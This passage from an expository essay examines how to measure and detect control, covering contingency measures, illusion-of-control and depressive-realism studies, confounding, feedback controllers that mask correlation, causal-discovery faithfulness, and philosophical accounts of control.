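But Ann's probability of success is higher than Dan's by only 1/4. This is smaller than ΔP because the two figures use different comparisons. ΔP compares a vote for the motion with a vote against it. Comparing Ann with Dan is like replacing her vote with a coin toss, which would still give her what she wanted in half the cases where she was decisive. Both figures are correct, but anyone who reports one has to say what the alternative to the action was.

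It also matters whether people vote independently. If Ben and Cara always want what Dan wants, he succeeds every time but is never decisive. Similarly, the dummy thermostat's success rate of 0.95 is all luck. The working thermostat has the same success rate, but only 0.10 of it is luck and the other 0.85 is decisiveness.

This last division assumes that the thermostat never makes things worse, but it might sometimes overshoot and spoil an hour that would have been comfortable without it. ΔP is the share of hours it rescues minus the share it spoils. With success rates of 0.95 and 0.10, it could rescue 85 per cent of hours and spoil none, or rescue as many as 90 per cent and spoil 5 per cent. A ΔP of zero therefore does not prove that the device is a dummy, because it could also rescue and spoil equal numbers of hours.

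*Power and Luck* objects to how Barry, and later Keith Dowding, separate power from luck. Dowding holds that some groups are "systematically lucky" because society works in ways that give them what they want without their having to act. Calling this luck can make it sound like chance, when other people may be arranging matters to suit the group because they know what it could do to them. If so, the group's ability to act helps explain the result, and we should not conclude that it has no power merely because it did nothing. If others would have made the same arrangements for a group that was unable to act, "luck" is the right word, even if the group benefits regularly.

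### How people judge control

Jenkins and Ward tested whether ordinary people judge control by contingency. On each trial, a telephone company employee pressed one of two buttons, and one of two outcomes appeared. After 60 trials, the employee rated how much control the choice of button had given, from 0 to 100, and then went on to another of the five problems. The experimenters told the employees beforehand that the right answer might be zero, and that control meant being able to produce either outcome.

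For some people the outcomes were "score" and "no score", and their task was to score as often as possible. For others the outcomes were a circle and a square, and before each trial they had to announce which one they were trying to produce. The table gives the median ratings of those who pressed the buttons.

| Chance of the first outcome with button 1 | With button 2 | ΔP | Rating: trying to score | Rating: trying to produce either shape |
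|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 72.5 | 50 |
| 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 55 | 40 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 55 | 65 |

People who were trying to score gave their highest rating of control to a problem in which the buttons made no difference but the score light came on 80 per cent of the time. Across the 46 people whose results Jenkins and Ward could use, the correlation between rated control and the number of successes was 0.70. With the number of successes held constant, the correlation between rated control and actual contingency averaged only 0.13 and was not significantly different from zero in any group. Half of the 46 had only watched somebody else press the buttons, and their ratings followed the same pattern.

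The 55 in the third row, where one shape appeared only 13 per cent of the time, arose because people in this group tended to announce the more common shape. They got what they had announced on an average of 39 trials out of 60, whereas announcing each shape equally often would have given 30. They were predicting the outcome and mistook their success for control. A chameleon in the Senate would make the same mistake if he believed his votes were getting the bills passed.

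Perhaps they took "control" to mean "getting what you want" and knew that they could not alter the outcomes. A second experiment, with 32 students, tested this. Half the students estimated how often they could produce an outcome if they tried for it and how often it would appear if they tried for its opposite. The rest compared their own performance with that of somebody who chose buttons by tossing a coin. These are the two comparisons that gave 1/2 and 1/4 for Ann. Neither set of estimates followed the real contingencies or agreed with the students' own ratings of control.

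In a third experiment, with 24 students, Jenkins and Ward gave examples first, telling some students that they would have no influence in one practice problem even though successes would be frequent. This weakened the link between successes and ratings, but the ratings came no closer to the actual contingencies. Each group had only eight students, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Students made the same mistake in the second experiment when they read a table of results instead of pressing buttons. Those in the scoring group gave a median rating of 77 to imaginary results with 48 successes and no contingency, but only 50 to results with 40 successes and a contingency of 0.7.

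Jenkins and Ward suggest that people assume by default that nothing happens unless somebody makes it happen, just as chairs do not usually move until someone pushes them. If the outcome never occurs without the action, ΔP equals the probability of success, so judging control by success is correct. This method fails when the outcome would be good even without the action. Jenkins and Ward asked all 102 participants about a person who always made the same response and always got the same outcome. Of these, 49 said that he had complete control and 30 said that they were uncertain. Uncertainty was the better answer, because nobody had seen what would happen after a different response.

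People can detect contingency to some extent. *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* describes later work in which people's judgements responded to quite small changes in ΔP. In those experiments, frequent outcomes still raised the ratings when ΔP was zero, an error called the *outcome density effect* or, more broadly, the illusion of control. Lorraine Allan and Jenkins found in 1980 that this effect was weaker when people had a single button to press or leave alone, perhaps because it is then easier to see what happens without the action.

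### Are depressed people better judges?

In experiments published in 1979, Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson had students choose on each trial whether to press a button, after which a green light either came on or did not. In the "25-25" condition, the light came on in 25 per cent of trials with a press and 25 per cent of trials without one. In the "75-75" condition, both figures were 75 per cent. Pressing therefore made no difference to how often the light came on in either condition (ΔP = 0). Students who were not depressed thought they had considerable control when the light came on often, while mildly depressed students judged their control more accurately. This result became known as *depressive realism*.

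The interpretation depends on which moments count as "without the action". *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes experiments in which Msetfi and colleagues found the difference only when the light was frequent and there were long gaps between trials. During the gaps, nobody could press the button and the light never came on. Suppose a student sees the light on 15 of the 20 trials when she presses and on 15 of the 20 when she doesn't. ΔP is zero. If she also counts 40 equally long stretches between trials, the light came on in only 15 of 60 periods without a press. ΔP is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, so by this count the students who thought they had control were right.

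Participants' actions also affect the evidence they get. Hannah, Allan and Siegel showed with simulations and an experiment that people who face the same programmed contingency can encounter very different actual ones. Someone who presses on 38 of 40 trials in the 75-75 condition has only two trials to learn what happens when she doesn't press. The light may come on in neither, one or both, so the ΔP she sees may be about 0.75, 0.25 or −0.25. *Illusions of causality* suggests that depressed people may avoid some errors because they are more passive. If they press less often, they see fewer lights follow a press and learn more about what happens when they don't press.

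Studies of patients also give reason to doubt depressive realism. In *Depressive realism and clinical depression* (2010), people with major depression underestimated the control they had. They were less likely than others to claim control when they had none, but largely because they thought the desired outcome had occurred less often. This looks more like general pessimism than good judgement about contingency, since a person who always gives low ratings will be right whenever the true value is zero. *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample* (2018) found a robust illusion of control but no depressive realism.

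*Sadder ≠ Wiser* (Dev, Moore and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger, preregistered test with 246 online workers and 134 students. Participants had 40 rounds with a button and a light. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes three conditions: no control with the light on a quarter of the time, no control with the light on three-quarters of the time, and some control, with the light on three-quarters of the time after a press. Online workers with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control, the opposite of the 1979 result, and the researchers thought anxiety might be responsible. Among the students, depression made little difference. Dev and colleagues conclude that depressive realism is not replicable.

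They were testing whether depression improves people's judgement, so their result is not evidence against the outcome density effect. Together, the experiments are stronger evidence for Jenkins and Ward's finding that people readily mistake frequent success for control than for any claim about who is immune to this mistake.

### Learned helplessness

For their work on animals, Steven Maier and Martin Seligman defined an outcome in a 1976 review as uncontrollable if, for every voluntary response, its probability is the same whether or not the animal makes that response. A contingency of zero for one response is therefore not enough to make an outcome uncontrollable. The tenant of the dummy room cannot change the temperature with the dial, but if she can change it by opening a window, it is not uncontrollable for her in this sense.

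Their best-known experiment, from 1967, kept the outcomes the same and varied only the contingency. Dogs in one group could stop electric shocks by pressing a panel with their heads. Each dog in a second group received shocks of the same length as a dog in the first, but pressing its panel did nothing. A third group received no shocks. The experimenters then put all the dogs in a box where they could escape further shocks by jumping over a barrier. Most dogs from the second group failed to escape, while those from the other two groups usually learned to. Since the first two groups had received the same shocks, the shocks alone could not explain the difference.

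In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Seligman and Maier concluded that passivity is an unlearned response to prolonged unpleasant events, and that animals learn that they have control. This reversed their original explanation, which was that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference and expected this to continue. Later research on the brain, mostly in rats, indicated that the passivity depends on a group of cells in the brainstem called the dorsal raphe nucleus. When an animal can stop the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those cells.

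The revision keeps the definition of an uncontrollable outcome, because whether a panel stops the shock is a fact about the apparatus. It changes the account of what the animals detect. A dog with a useless panel may have become passive because it lacked the experience of control that would have prevented this, without having worked out that two probabilities were equal.

### When the action and the outcome share a cause

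So far we have not distinguished how often an outcome follows an action from how often it would follow if we made the action happen. The two can be very different. Suppose we replace the dummy thermostat with another that also has no effect on the heating but contains a relay on the same electrical circuit as the central plant, so that the relay clicks whenever the plant runs. The plant runs 80 per cent of the time. The room is comfortable 95 per cent of the time when the plant is running and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't.

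Someone who logs clicks and temperatures will find a contingency of 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, the same as for the working thermostat. But if we make the relay click by hand all day, the plant still runs 80 per cent of the time, so the room is comfortable for (0.80 × 0.95) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 78 per cent of the day. If we keep the relay silent, the room is also comfortable for 78 per cent of the day, so the contingency under intervention is zero.

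The chameleon's score has the same fault. The mood of the Senate determines both how he votes and whether the bill passes, so his votes and the results match. To find p₁ and p₂ as Dahl defined them, we would have to know what the Senate would do if somebody made the chameleon vote the other way.

A shared cause can also hide control. The patient who wonders whether to call a doctor could be one of 2,000 people, 1,000 with a mild illness and 1,000 with a severe one. The doctor would help in both cases, but the severely ill would be much more likely to call.

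| Illness | Called a doctor | Of these, recovered | Did not call | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 95 | 900 | 810 |
| Severe | 900 | 450 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 545 | 1,000 | 830 |

From the totals, ΔP is 0.545 − 0.830 = −0.285, as though calling a doctor made recovery less likely. But if everybody called, we would expect 95 per cent of the mild cases and 50 per cent of the severe ones to recover, or 72.5 per cent overall. If nobody called, we would expect 90 and 20 per cent to recover, or 55 per cent overall. The contingency under intervention is therefore 0.725 − 0.550 = 0.175.

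The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(O | a) is the probability of the outcome among cases where the action happened to occur, and P(O | do(a)) is its probability if we intervene to make the action occur while leaving everything else to run as it normally does. For control we need

ΔP = P(O | do(a)) − P(O | do(0)).

In Jenkins and Ward's laboratory the two readings agreed, apart from sampling error, because a punched tape fixed in advance which outcome would follow each button on each trial. Nothing that led a person to choose one button could also affect what was on the tape. Outside the laboratory, we can rule out such shared causes by letting a coin decide who acts. Where we can't do that, we can sometimes compare people for whom the shared causes are the same, as we did with the mild and severe cases, but only if we know which causes to look for.

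We must also intervene on the thermostat itself, not just the boiler. Firing the boiler at random hours shows what the boiler does to the temperature, but a working thermostat contributes by firing it at the right hours. A thermostat that does this well can even make the correlation between boiler and temperature disappear. To measure its contribution, we should disable the whole device on randomly chosen days and leave it alone on the others. The April figures of 0.95 and 0.10 have to come from a comparison of this kind. Even then, the difference between the two figures can be zero for a thermostat that heats the room, if a backup takes over when it is disabled.

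## Why correlation does not show what is controlled

The boiler heats the winter room, and nothing in the thermostat measures the weather. But a month's log of the room's temperature and the boiler's gas consumption could mislead someone who has never heard of thermostats. The boiler burns a lot of gas on freezing nights and much less on milder ones, while the room stays at 20 degrees. Gas consumption therefore closely follows the outdoor temperature and appears unrelated to the indoor temperature.

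### The feedback loop

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, describes a feedback controller using four quantities: a perception p, a reference value r, an output o and a disturbance d. In a heated room, p is the temperature at the sensor, r is the number on the dial, o is the heat that the heating system supplies, and d is everything else that warms or cools the room. These quantities affect one another in a circle:

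1. The sensor measures p.
2. The controller subtracts p from r. The difference, r − p, is the *error*.
3. The error determines o. The further the room is below the reference value, the more heat the system supplies.
4. Together, o and d change p.
5. The sensor measures the new p, and the process repeats.

The disturbance appears only in the fourth step. A controller can oppose disturbances without measuring them, though people often assume it has to measure them and calculate how to offset them. A device that worked only in that way would leave every disturbance it failed to measure unopposed. A thermostat doesn't need a draught detector, because a draught cools the air and the thermostat responds to that. Some heating systems also have an outdoor sensor, which lets them start before the room cools. Kennaway claims that measuring disturbances can improve control but cannot replace sensing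 the variable itself.

In a *proportional controller*, the output is proportional to the error:

o = c(r − p)

dp/dt = ko + d

Here c is the *gain*, which sets how strongly the controller responds to an error, k converts output into a rate of temperature change, and dp/dt is the rate at which the temperature changes. (In this section p is a temperature and not a probability.)

Suppose a room has a heat pump that can both heat and cool, and the sun warms the room by 5 degrees per hour. Let k = 1, c = 10, d = 5 and r = 20. Without the controller, o is 0 and the temperature drifts upwards by 5 degrees every hour. (In a real room, heat escaping through the walls would slow this down.) With the controller,

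dp/dt = kc(r − p) + d = 10(20 − p) + 5.

The temperature stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

p = r + d/(kc) = 20.5.

The temperature therefore settles at 20.5 degrees, half a degree above the reference value. The output is then 10(20 − 20.5) = −5, so the cooling exactly offsets the sun. The distance to 20.5 shrinks in proportion to e^(−kct), and after half an hour less than 1 per cent of the initial distance is left.

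That half-degree offset is necessary because at exactly 20 degrees the error would be zero, the heat pump would stop and the sun would start warming the room again. Raising the gain c to 100 would reduce the offset to 0.05 degrees, but if heat takes time to reach the sensor, too high a gain makes the temperature swing back and forth. For a similar loop, Kennaway puts the limit on the gain at about one divided by the delay.

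Another remedy is to add a term that accumulates past errors:

o = c(r − p) + b∫(r − p)dt.

With this *integral* term, the temperature can settle only at the reference value, because any remaining error would keep changing the total. Once the error is zero, the accumulated total alone supplies the −5.

The table shows where the proportional controller settles in three kinds of weather.

| Weather | Disturbance | Output | Temperature with controller | Without controller |
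|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | −5 | 5 | 19.5 | falls 5 degrees an hour |
| Overcast | 0 | 0 | 20 | stays the same |
| Sun | 5 | −5 | 20.5 | rises 5 degrees an hour |

An observer whose thermometer is only accurate to within a degree or two would probably see no connection between the heat pump's output and the room's temperature. With a perfect thermometer, he would find a perfect negative correlation, because the room is coldest when the heating is at its highest, and he might conclude that the heat pump cools the room.

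### Where the correlation goes

Kennaway simulated a controller with only an integral term, with r fixed at 0 and p equal to o + d. The disturbance d drifted at random for 1,000 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
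| Output and disturbance | No, only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

The correlations are close to zero between variables with a direct causal link and close to −1 between variables without one. Control was good, since the disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the controlled variable. Without the controller, the two would have been identical.

The first figure is zero for a mathematical reason. In this loop the output changes at a rate proportional to the error, which is simply −p. The controlled variable is therefore proportional to the output's rate of change, and a quantity that ends a period where it began has no correlation with its own rate of change over that period:

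∫ o (do/dt) dt = ½(o_end² − o_start²) = 0.

The other two figures follow from this one. Since p = o + d and p is uncorrelated with o, the covariance of p with d must equal the variance of p. Their correlation is the standard deviation of p divided by that of d, or 1/23.2 = 0.043. The same reasoning gives a correlation of −0.999 between the output and the disturbance. By this calculation, the 0.043 is a real correlation that would persist in a longer run, although Kennaway treats it as indistinguishable from zero. This correlation shrinks as the controller improves.

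However, a zero correlation between output and variable does not show that control is good. When Kennaway made the disturbances change ten times faster than the controller could respond, the correlation was still zero. A successful controller differs in that its output mirrors the disturbance while the variable hardly moves.

Kennaway describes a tracking task in which people produce the same pattern. A participant uses a mouse to keep a moving mark on a computer screen in line with a fixed one. The moving mark's position is the sum of the mouse's position and a slowly drifting disturbance, which the program generates and the participant cannot see. According to Kennaway, the correlation between mouse and disturbance is typically about −0.99, while the correlation between mouse and moving mark is close to zero. These figures are informal, and the only individual score he gives is his own,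 −0.987. For experimental evidence, he cites articles by Powers (1978) and by Marken and Horth (2011).

In older stimulus-response terms, the mark is the stimulus and the hand movement is the response. The two are almost uncorrelated, yet the participant could not do the task blindfolded. If she decided to hold the mark an inch to the left instead, her hand would move without any prior change in the stimulus, because her reference value had changed. The task does not show how much of human behaviour works this way, because its designer made sure the participant had something to control.

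### Friedman's thermostat

Economists face a version of this problem. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a very changeable climate. He compared inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good thermostat, set to a gradually falling temperature.

His explanation uses the equation MV = Py, where M is the quantity of money, V is its velocity (roughly, how often each dollar is spent), P is the price level and y is output. To keep prices stable, the Federal Reserve has to adjust the money supply to offset changes in velocity and output. From 1988 to 1997, while velocity was rising, the Fed held money growth to 3.2 per cent a year. When velocity then fell, the Fed let money grow by 7.5 per cent a year. Inflation stayed relatively low and stable throughout, so someone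 who looked only at money and prices might conclude that money had no effect on prices.

The economist Nick Rowe drew this lesson and named it "Milton Friedman's thermostat". In a passage that The American Prospect quotes, he imagines a passenger in a car whose driver keeps a constant speed on a hilly road. The passenger doesn't know what a gas pedal does or that hills slow cars down. He sees the pedal go up and down and the car climb and descend, but neither seems to affect the speed.

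The same reasoning applies to forecasts. *monetary policy analysis is hard* (2017) quotes economists who found that measured inflation expectations did not help predict inflation. They thought this was probably a side effect of the central bank's success in stabilising expectations, and did not conclude that expectations were unimportant.

Rowe's argument has a limit, because a pedal connected to nothing would also have no correlation with the speed. The missing correlation is therefore not evidence for or against the driver's control. One way to get better evidence is to watch the controller reach the end of its range. *Economic analogies furiously sleep in the collective unconscious* (2012) reproduces another passage by Rowe, in which the driver holds the pedal to the floor on a very steep hill and the car slows down anyway. This suggests that the driver had been using the pedal to offset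 the gentler hills. The steep hill is Rowe's metaphor for a slump in which interest rates have already fallen to zero and the central bank cannot cut them further.

Friedman's own evidence instead comes from comparing a period of bad control with a period of good control. This could mislead us if the later period was just calmer, but he points out that velocity was unusually unstable in the 1990s. However, he also blames the Federal Reserve for causing much of the instability in the earlier period. By his account, the earlier policy was therefore worse than no control, so the comparison exaggerates what the later policy achieved relative to doing nothing.

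### What a regression can recover

Shalizi (2021), in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference*, works through a simple case in which a statistician can sometimes find the hidden effect. Every morning Shalizi measures the outdoor temperature X and sets his heating and cooling system to remove C degrees from the house, where a negative C means heating. The indoor temperature is Y. With e₁ for his errors in setting the system and e₂ for other random fluctuations,

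C = a + bX + e₁

Y = X − C + e₂ = (1 − b)X − a − e₁ + e₂.

If he wants the house to average 20 degrees whatever the weather, he needs b = 1 and a = −20. Then

Y = 20 − e₁ + e₂.

The outdoor temperature has dropped out. It still affects the house, but the system cancels the effect, so X and Y are uncorrelated.

The correlation between C and Y almost disappears too. Suppose X has a standard deviation of 8 degrees, and e₁ and e₂ each have a standard deviation of half a degree. The correlation is −0.04, even though each extra degree of cooling makes the house exactly one degree cooler.

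A regression of Y on both X and C nevertheless gives the right answer. It compares days with the same outdoor temperature, on some of which Shalizi has mistakenly set the cooling slightly too high, making the house too cool. His mistakes act as small experiments, and with enough data the statistician will find that X and C have equal and opposite effects. If Shalizi made no mistakes, C would always equal X − 20, and the regression could not separate their effects.

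The regression depends on a record of the outdoor temperature. Without one, the statistician would have to regress Y on C alone, and would estimate that a degree of cooling lowers the indoor temperature by 0.004 degrees instead of 1.

Even a nearly complete record of the disturbances may not show what is controlled when the controller uses feedback. In one of Kennaway's simulations, an observer could measure disturbances that accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in the total disturbance. The controlled variable was exactly equal to the output plus all the disturbances, but its correlation with the output plus the measured disturbances was only 0.132. A regression of the variable on that sum would have put the sum's effect at about 0.02, when the true figure was 1. The controller had also been offsetting the unmeasured disturbances, which were much larger than the variations left in the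 variable.

### The test for the controlled variable

Since passive observation is so unreliable, William Powers proposed an experiment, which he called the test for the controlled variable. For an investigator who knows nothing about the heat pump in the earlier example, it would go roughly as follows:

1. Guess which variable is under control, such as the air temperature.
2. Disturb it, for example with an electric heater.
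3. Predict what the disturbance would do if nothing opposed it. This heater should warm the room by 5 degrees in the first hour.
4. Compare the prediction with what happens. If the room warms by 5 degrees, the guess was probably wrong. If it warms by only half a degree, something may be opposing the heater.
5. Look for whatever is offsetting the disturbance. Here the heat pump has started cooling.
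6. Block it and try again. If the room now warms by 5 degrees an hour, the heat pump was responsible.

An experimenter who changes one thing and sees no change in another normally concludes that the first does not affect the second. In Powers's test, a lack of change despite a clear physical route for an effect is the first sign of control.

In the dummy room, the test would correctly show that something is controlling the temperature. At the last step, disconnecting the dummy would make no difference, but shutting down the central plant would. In the mild-day room, putting a block of ice next to the sensor would start the boiler, showing that the thermostat works. The test can therefore show that a device has control before the device has needed to use it.

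If the investigator opens every window in January, the room may fall to 12 degrees even with the boiler at full power, and he may wrongly conclude that nothing was controlling the temperature. Kennaway notes that the disturbance has to be of a size and speed that the controller can handle. The investigator also has to understand the room well to make the prediction in the third step. Thick stone walls can keep the temperature steady without any controller, so a small change in temperature is not enough to show control.

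The investigator may also have guessed a variable that is close to the controlled one. A thermostat controls the temperature of its own sensor, which is normally the same as the temperature of the room. Suppose the thermostat turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 21, and a candle beside it keeps the sensor 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. On a cold day, the sensor stays between 20 and 21 degrees while the room falls to between 15 and 16. Someone who measured only the room would find that lighting the candle had cooled it. Kennaway adds that if this person then noticed the furnace producing less heat, they might look for a mechanism by which it detects candles.

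A change in the reference value can also look like a failure of control, as when a tenant turns the dial to 23 during the test and the temperature rises. With living things, identifying the reference and the sensor is often the hardest part. Kennaway says it is easy to show that mammals control their deep body temperature but harder to find out how they sense it.

The last step of the test is close to the comparison that ΔP requires, because it compares what happens when the controller is working and when it isn't. The following figures, invented to match the earlier April figures, show how this comparison differs from comparing moments when the boiler is on and off.

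| Condition | Hours | Comfortable hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat connected, boiler firing | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| Thermostat connected, boiler idle | 320 | 304 | 95% |
| Thermostat disconnected | 720 | 72 | 10% |

The difference between the first two rows is zero, but comparing the thermostat connected with the thermostat disconnected still gives a ΔP of 0.85. The boiler fires in the hours that would otherwise have been cold, much as it was the severely ill patients who called a doctor.

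### The faithfulness assumption

Many methods for inferring causes from observational data assume that this kind of cancellation does not happen. Researchers usually represent causes as a *directed acyclic graph*, a set of variables joined by arrows in which following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. Given such a graph, the Markov condition specifies which variables must be independent. The *faithfulness* assumption is that there are no other independences in the data. In the simplest case, faithfulness means that if X causes Y and no other causal relationships are involved, X and Y must be correlated.

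The assumption is still common. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) notes that two of the main families of causal discovery methods, constraint-based and traditional score-based, typically depend on it, and that it can fail when effects along several causal paths cancel out.

The usual defence is that an exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. *Statistical and Causal Robustness for Causal Null Hypothesis Tests* (2023) gives an example in which raising A by one unit raises Y by 2, but A is also associated with another variable, U, that lowers Y by the same amount, so the two contributions cancel. If either coefficient were 2.1 instead of 2, the correlation would reappear. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) gives the general result that unfaithful models have measure zero if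 their parameters can vary continuously and are independent of one another. Under those conditions, the probability of picking an unfaithful model at random is zero.

The parameters of a control system are not independent. Shalizi set b to 1 because he knew how the outdoor temperature affected his house. If he had set it to 0.999, the cancellation would not be exact and, he remarks, everything would work as usual. That is true in principle, but with the figures used above, the correlation between indoor and outdoor temperature would be about 0.01, and detecting it would take about 80 years of daily readings. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) makes the same distinction between principle and practice. It cites a proof that violations have measure zero in the standard acyclic models, and also a study by Uhler and colleagues that found apparent violations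 surprisingly often in finite samples.

Feedback makes the problem worse because it does not require such precision. In Kennaway's simulated loop, the correlation between the output and the controlled variable stays zero at any gain, and more data will not change it. He calls such cases *robust* violations of faithfulness.

Researchers in causal inference can reply that these methods never covered Kennaway's loops, because a feedback loop is a cycle and the graphs must not contain cycles. Kennaway accepts this for the standard methods, but he examines several extensions to cyclic or changing systems and finds that each has some condition that excludes control systems. For example, one group recommends spacing measurements far enough apart for short-term effects to die out, but those effects may be the only evidence of the loop.

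Another reply is to weaken the assumption. Zhang and Spirtes showed that if a condition called triangle faithfulness holds, researchers can detect some other violations of faithfulness from the data. Kennaway tested this condition on a simulated loop in which the reference value also varied, and six of the twelve correlations that should have been non-zero were zero. He also argues that no method of this kind can succeed, because the data from his loops are faithful to a graph other than the true one. For instance, the correlations in his first simulation fit a graph that connects the output to the disturbance and leaves out the controlled variable, so a researcher would have no warning that anything was wrong.

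This is a strong objection to inferring causes from correlations alone when the system may contain a controller. It is less clear how often the objection matters in practice, since Kennaway used simulations and leaves open how much these effects distort the analysis of real data on genes or brains. Correlations can also disappear without a controller. In his capacitor example, the voltage completely determines the current, but the two are uncorrelated because the current depends on how fast the voltage is changing.

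### When intervening breaks the loop

Experiments are the standard remedy for misleading correlations, but their usefulness depends on which variable the experimenter changes. To find out what a room's temperature affects, an experimenter might use a heater to try to hold the room at 25 degrees while the thermostat is set to 20. The thermostat would offset a weak heater as it does any other disturbance. A heater strong enough to hold the room at 25 degrees would keep the boiler off permanently, so the experimenter would learn little about how the system normally works.

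Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, concludes that intervening on a variable and controlling it can be mutually exclusive. He starts with a bath with the tap running and the drain open. If we widen the drain, more water flows out at first, but the water level and pressure then fall until the outflow again equals the inflow. In the long run, the drain's size affects the water's depth but not the rate of outflow. A causal model of the bath at equilibrium therefore has an arrow from inflow to outflow and none from drain to outflow.

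That model fails if somebody holds the depth constant with a second tap, since the outflow will no longer match the inflow from the first. Dash and Druzdzel rejected equilibrium models like this one because, they argued, an adequate causal model should remain valid whichever of its variables we intervene on. Blom and colleagues concluded that such models "lack any obvious causal interpretation". Weinberger replies that they are valid as long as we leave certain variables alone, and that we can identify those variables from a model of how the system changes over time. For the bath, they are the depth, the pressure and the outflow, because fixing any of them breaks the feedback that brings the bath to equilibrium.

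His main example is the Watt governor, which regulated the speed of steam engines. Two balls on hinged arms spin with the engine. As it speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the supply of steam. The engine settles at a slightly lower speed when the load is heavier, as the equations in textbooks show, although the same textbooks commonly say that the governor keeps the speed constant whatever the load. The angle of the arms both responds to the speed and sets the valve, so the governor cannot let in more steam unless the engine has slowed. The governor is a proportional controller, and the loss of speed corresponds to the half degree in the room with the heat pump. Cruise control in a car has an integral term, so it can return to exactly the chosen speed.

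Weinberger thinks the emphasis on constancy has obscured the governor's other function, matching the supply of steam to the load. The heat pump likewise supplied 5 degrees an hour of cooling to match 5 degrees an hour of sunshine. But matching cannot distinguish a controller, since the bath's outflow also comes to match its inflow. The difference is that a good governor needs only a small change in speed to achieve the match, whereas the depth of the bath may have to change a great deal.

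His point about constancy applies more strongly in biology. *Homeostasis* is the process by which organisms keep quantities such as body temperature and blood pressure within a certain range. These quantities vary with sleep and exercise, so the common comparison with a thermostat that has a fixed setting is inexact. Some physiologists prefer the term *allostasis*, which emphasises how the body adjusts these quantities to meet expected demands. If long-term stress is keeping a patient's blood pressure high, a treatment that only lowers the pressure may fail because the body compensates in other ways. Weinberger recommends reducing the stress or changing how the body responds to it.

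Disconnecting the thermostat to measure ΔP also breaks the loop, but it lets the temperature change with the weather. If we held the temperature at 25 degrees instead, we would not learn what it would have been without the thermostat.

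## Why one success is not enough

Suppose the winter room's dial is at 12 degrees because the tenant has been away. She comes home late, stumbles in the dark and knocks the dial with her shoulder. The dial stops at 20, the boiler fires, and by morning the room is at 20 degrees. The outcome was open, and without the stumble the room would have stayed at 12. She therefore seems to meet both conditions, yet she did not control the temperature that night. (The thermostat did, but it had no say in the choice of 20.)

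The problem also arises with clear actions, not just with stumbles, which may not count as actions. In Joshua Shepherd's example, a hopeless batter named Frankie intends to hit a home run, shuts his eyes and swings hard, and the ball happens to clear the fence. Swinging a bat is an action, and the home run was neither inevitable nor the default outcome. The definition is consistent with this case because it is meant to give only necessary conditions, but an account of what control is needs something more.

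Both conditions are about a single occasion. To find out what is missing, we can ask what would have happened if either the circumstances or the goal had been different, while the other stayed the same. Would Frankie still have hit a home run if the pitch had been slightly faster? Could he have hit the ball somewhere else if he had wanted to?

### Changing the goal

In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, Daniel Dennett proposed that A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states A wants B to be in. The tenant controls the room's temperature in this sense because she can set the dial to 15, 20 or 25 and the room will reach that temperature. The words "normal range" mean that she doesn't have to be able to make the room hotter than domestic heating normally would. Frankie doesn't control the ball, because if he had wanted to tap it gently to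 his left, his chances would have been just as poor.

This defines what it is to have control, so it implies that the tenant had control of the temperature even on the night she stumbled. That seems right, but we still need to explain why she was not exercising that control by stumbling.

Dennett (2019) later used remote control and ballistic trajectories to show that causation and control are different. Someone who throws a stone causes it to land where it does but cannot steer it after letting go, whereas the pilot of a radio-controlled aeroplane can steer it in flight. A skilled thrower may control where the stone lands, but only through what she does before releasing it.

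John Bishop applied a similar idea to single actions. In a passage that Shepherd quotes, Bishop holds that an agent exercises control if, over a wide enough range of differences, a different intention would have led to correspondingly different behaviour. An example from Scott Sehon shows that the correspondence need not be exact. A pitcher tries to move his arm at 70 miles per hour and succeeds. He moves his arm fast on purpose, even though he would have moved it at the same speed if he had tried for 69 or 71.

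A thermostat with no dial, permanently set to 20 degrees at the factory, is a more extreme case. It has only one goal, but if it keeps the room at 20 degrees through frost and sunshine, most people would say it controls the temperature. We can explain this judgment by considering different circumstances, without imagining other goals.

### Success rates

Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control* (2013), measures control by how often an agent would succeed in carrying out the same plan across many circumstances. If d stands for the circumstances and a(d) for what the agent does in them when she tries to carry out the plan, her degree of control is the share of circumstances in which O(a(d), d) is true.

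For example, Bill throws darts at a bullseye in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and lands within five inches 82 times. His degree of control is therefore 0.11 for hitting the bullseye, 0.46 for landing within an inch and 0.82 for landing within five inches. None of these figures is more correct than the others, since each measures his control at a different level of success.

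Frankie's success rate also depends on which circumstances we include. If we repeated his swing with every detail the same, he might hit a home run every time, so we need to include pitches that are one mile per hour faster or an inch higher, and swings with a slightly different arc. We also need enough of them, because a set of one home run and one miss would give him a rate of 0.5.

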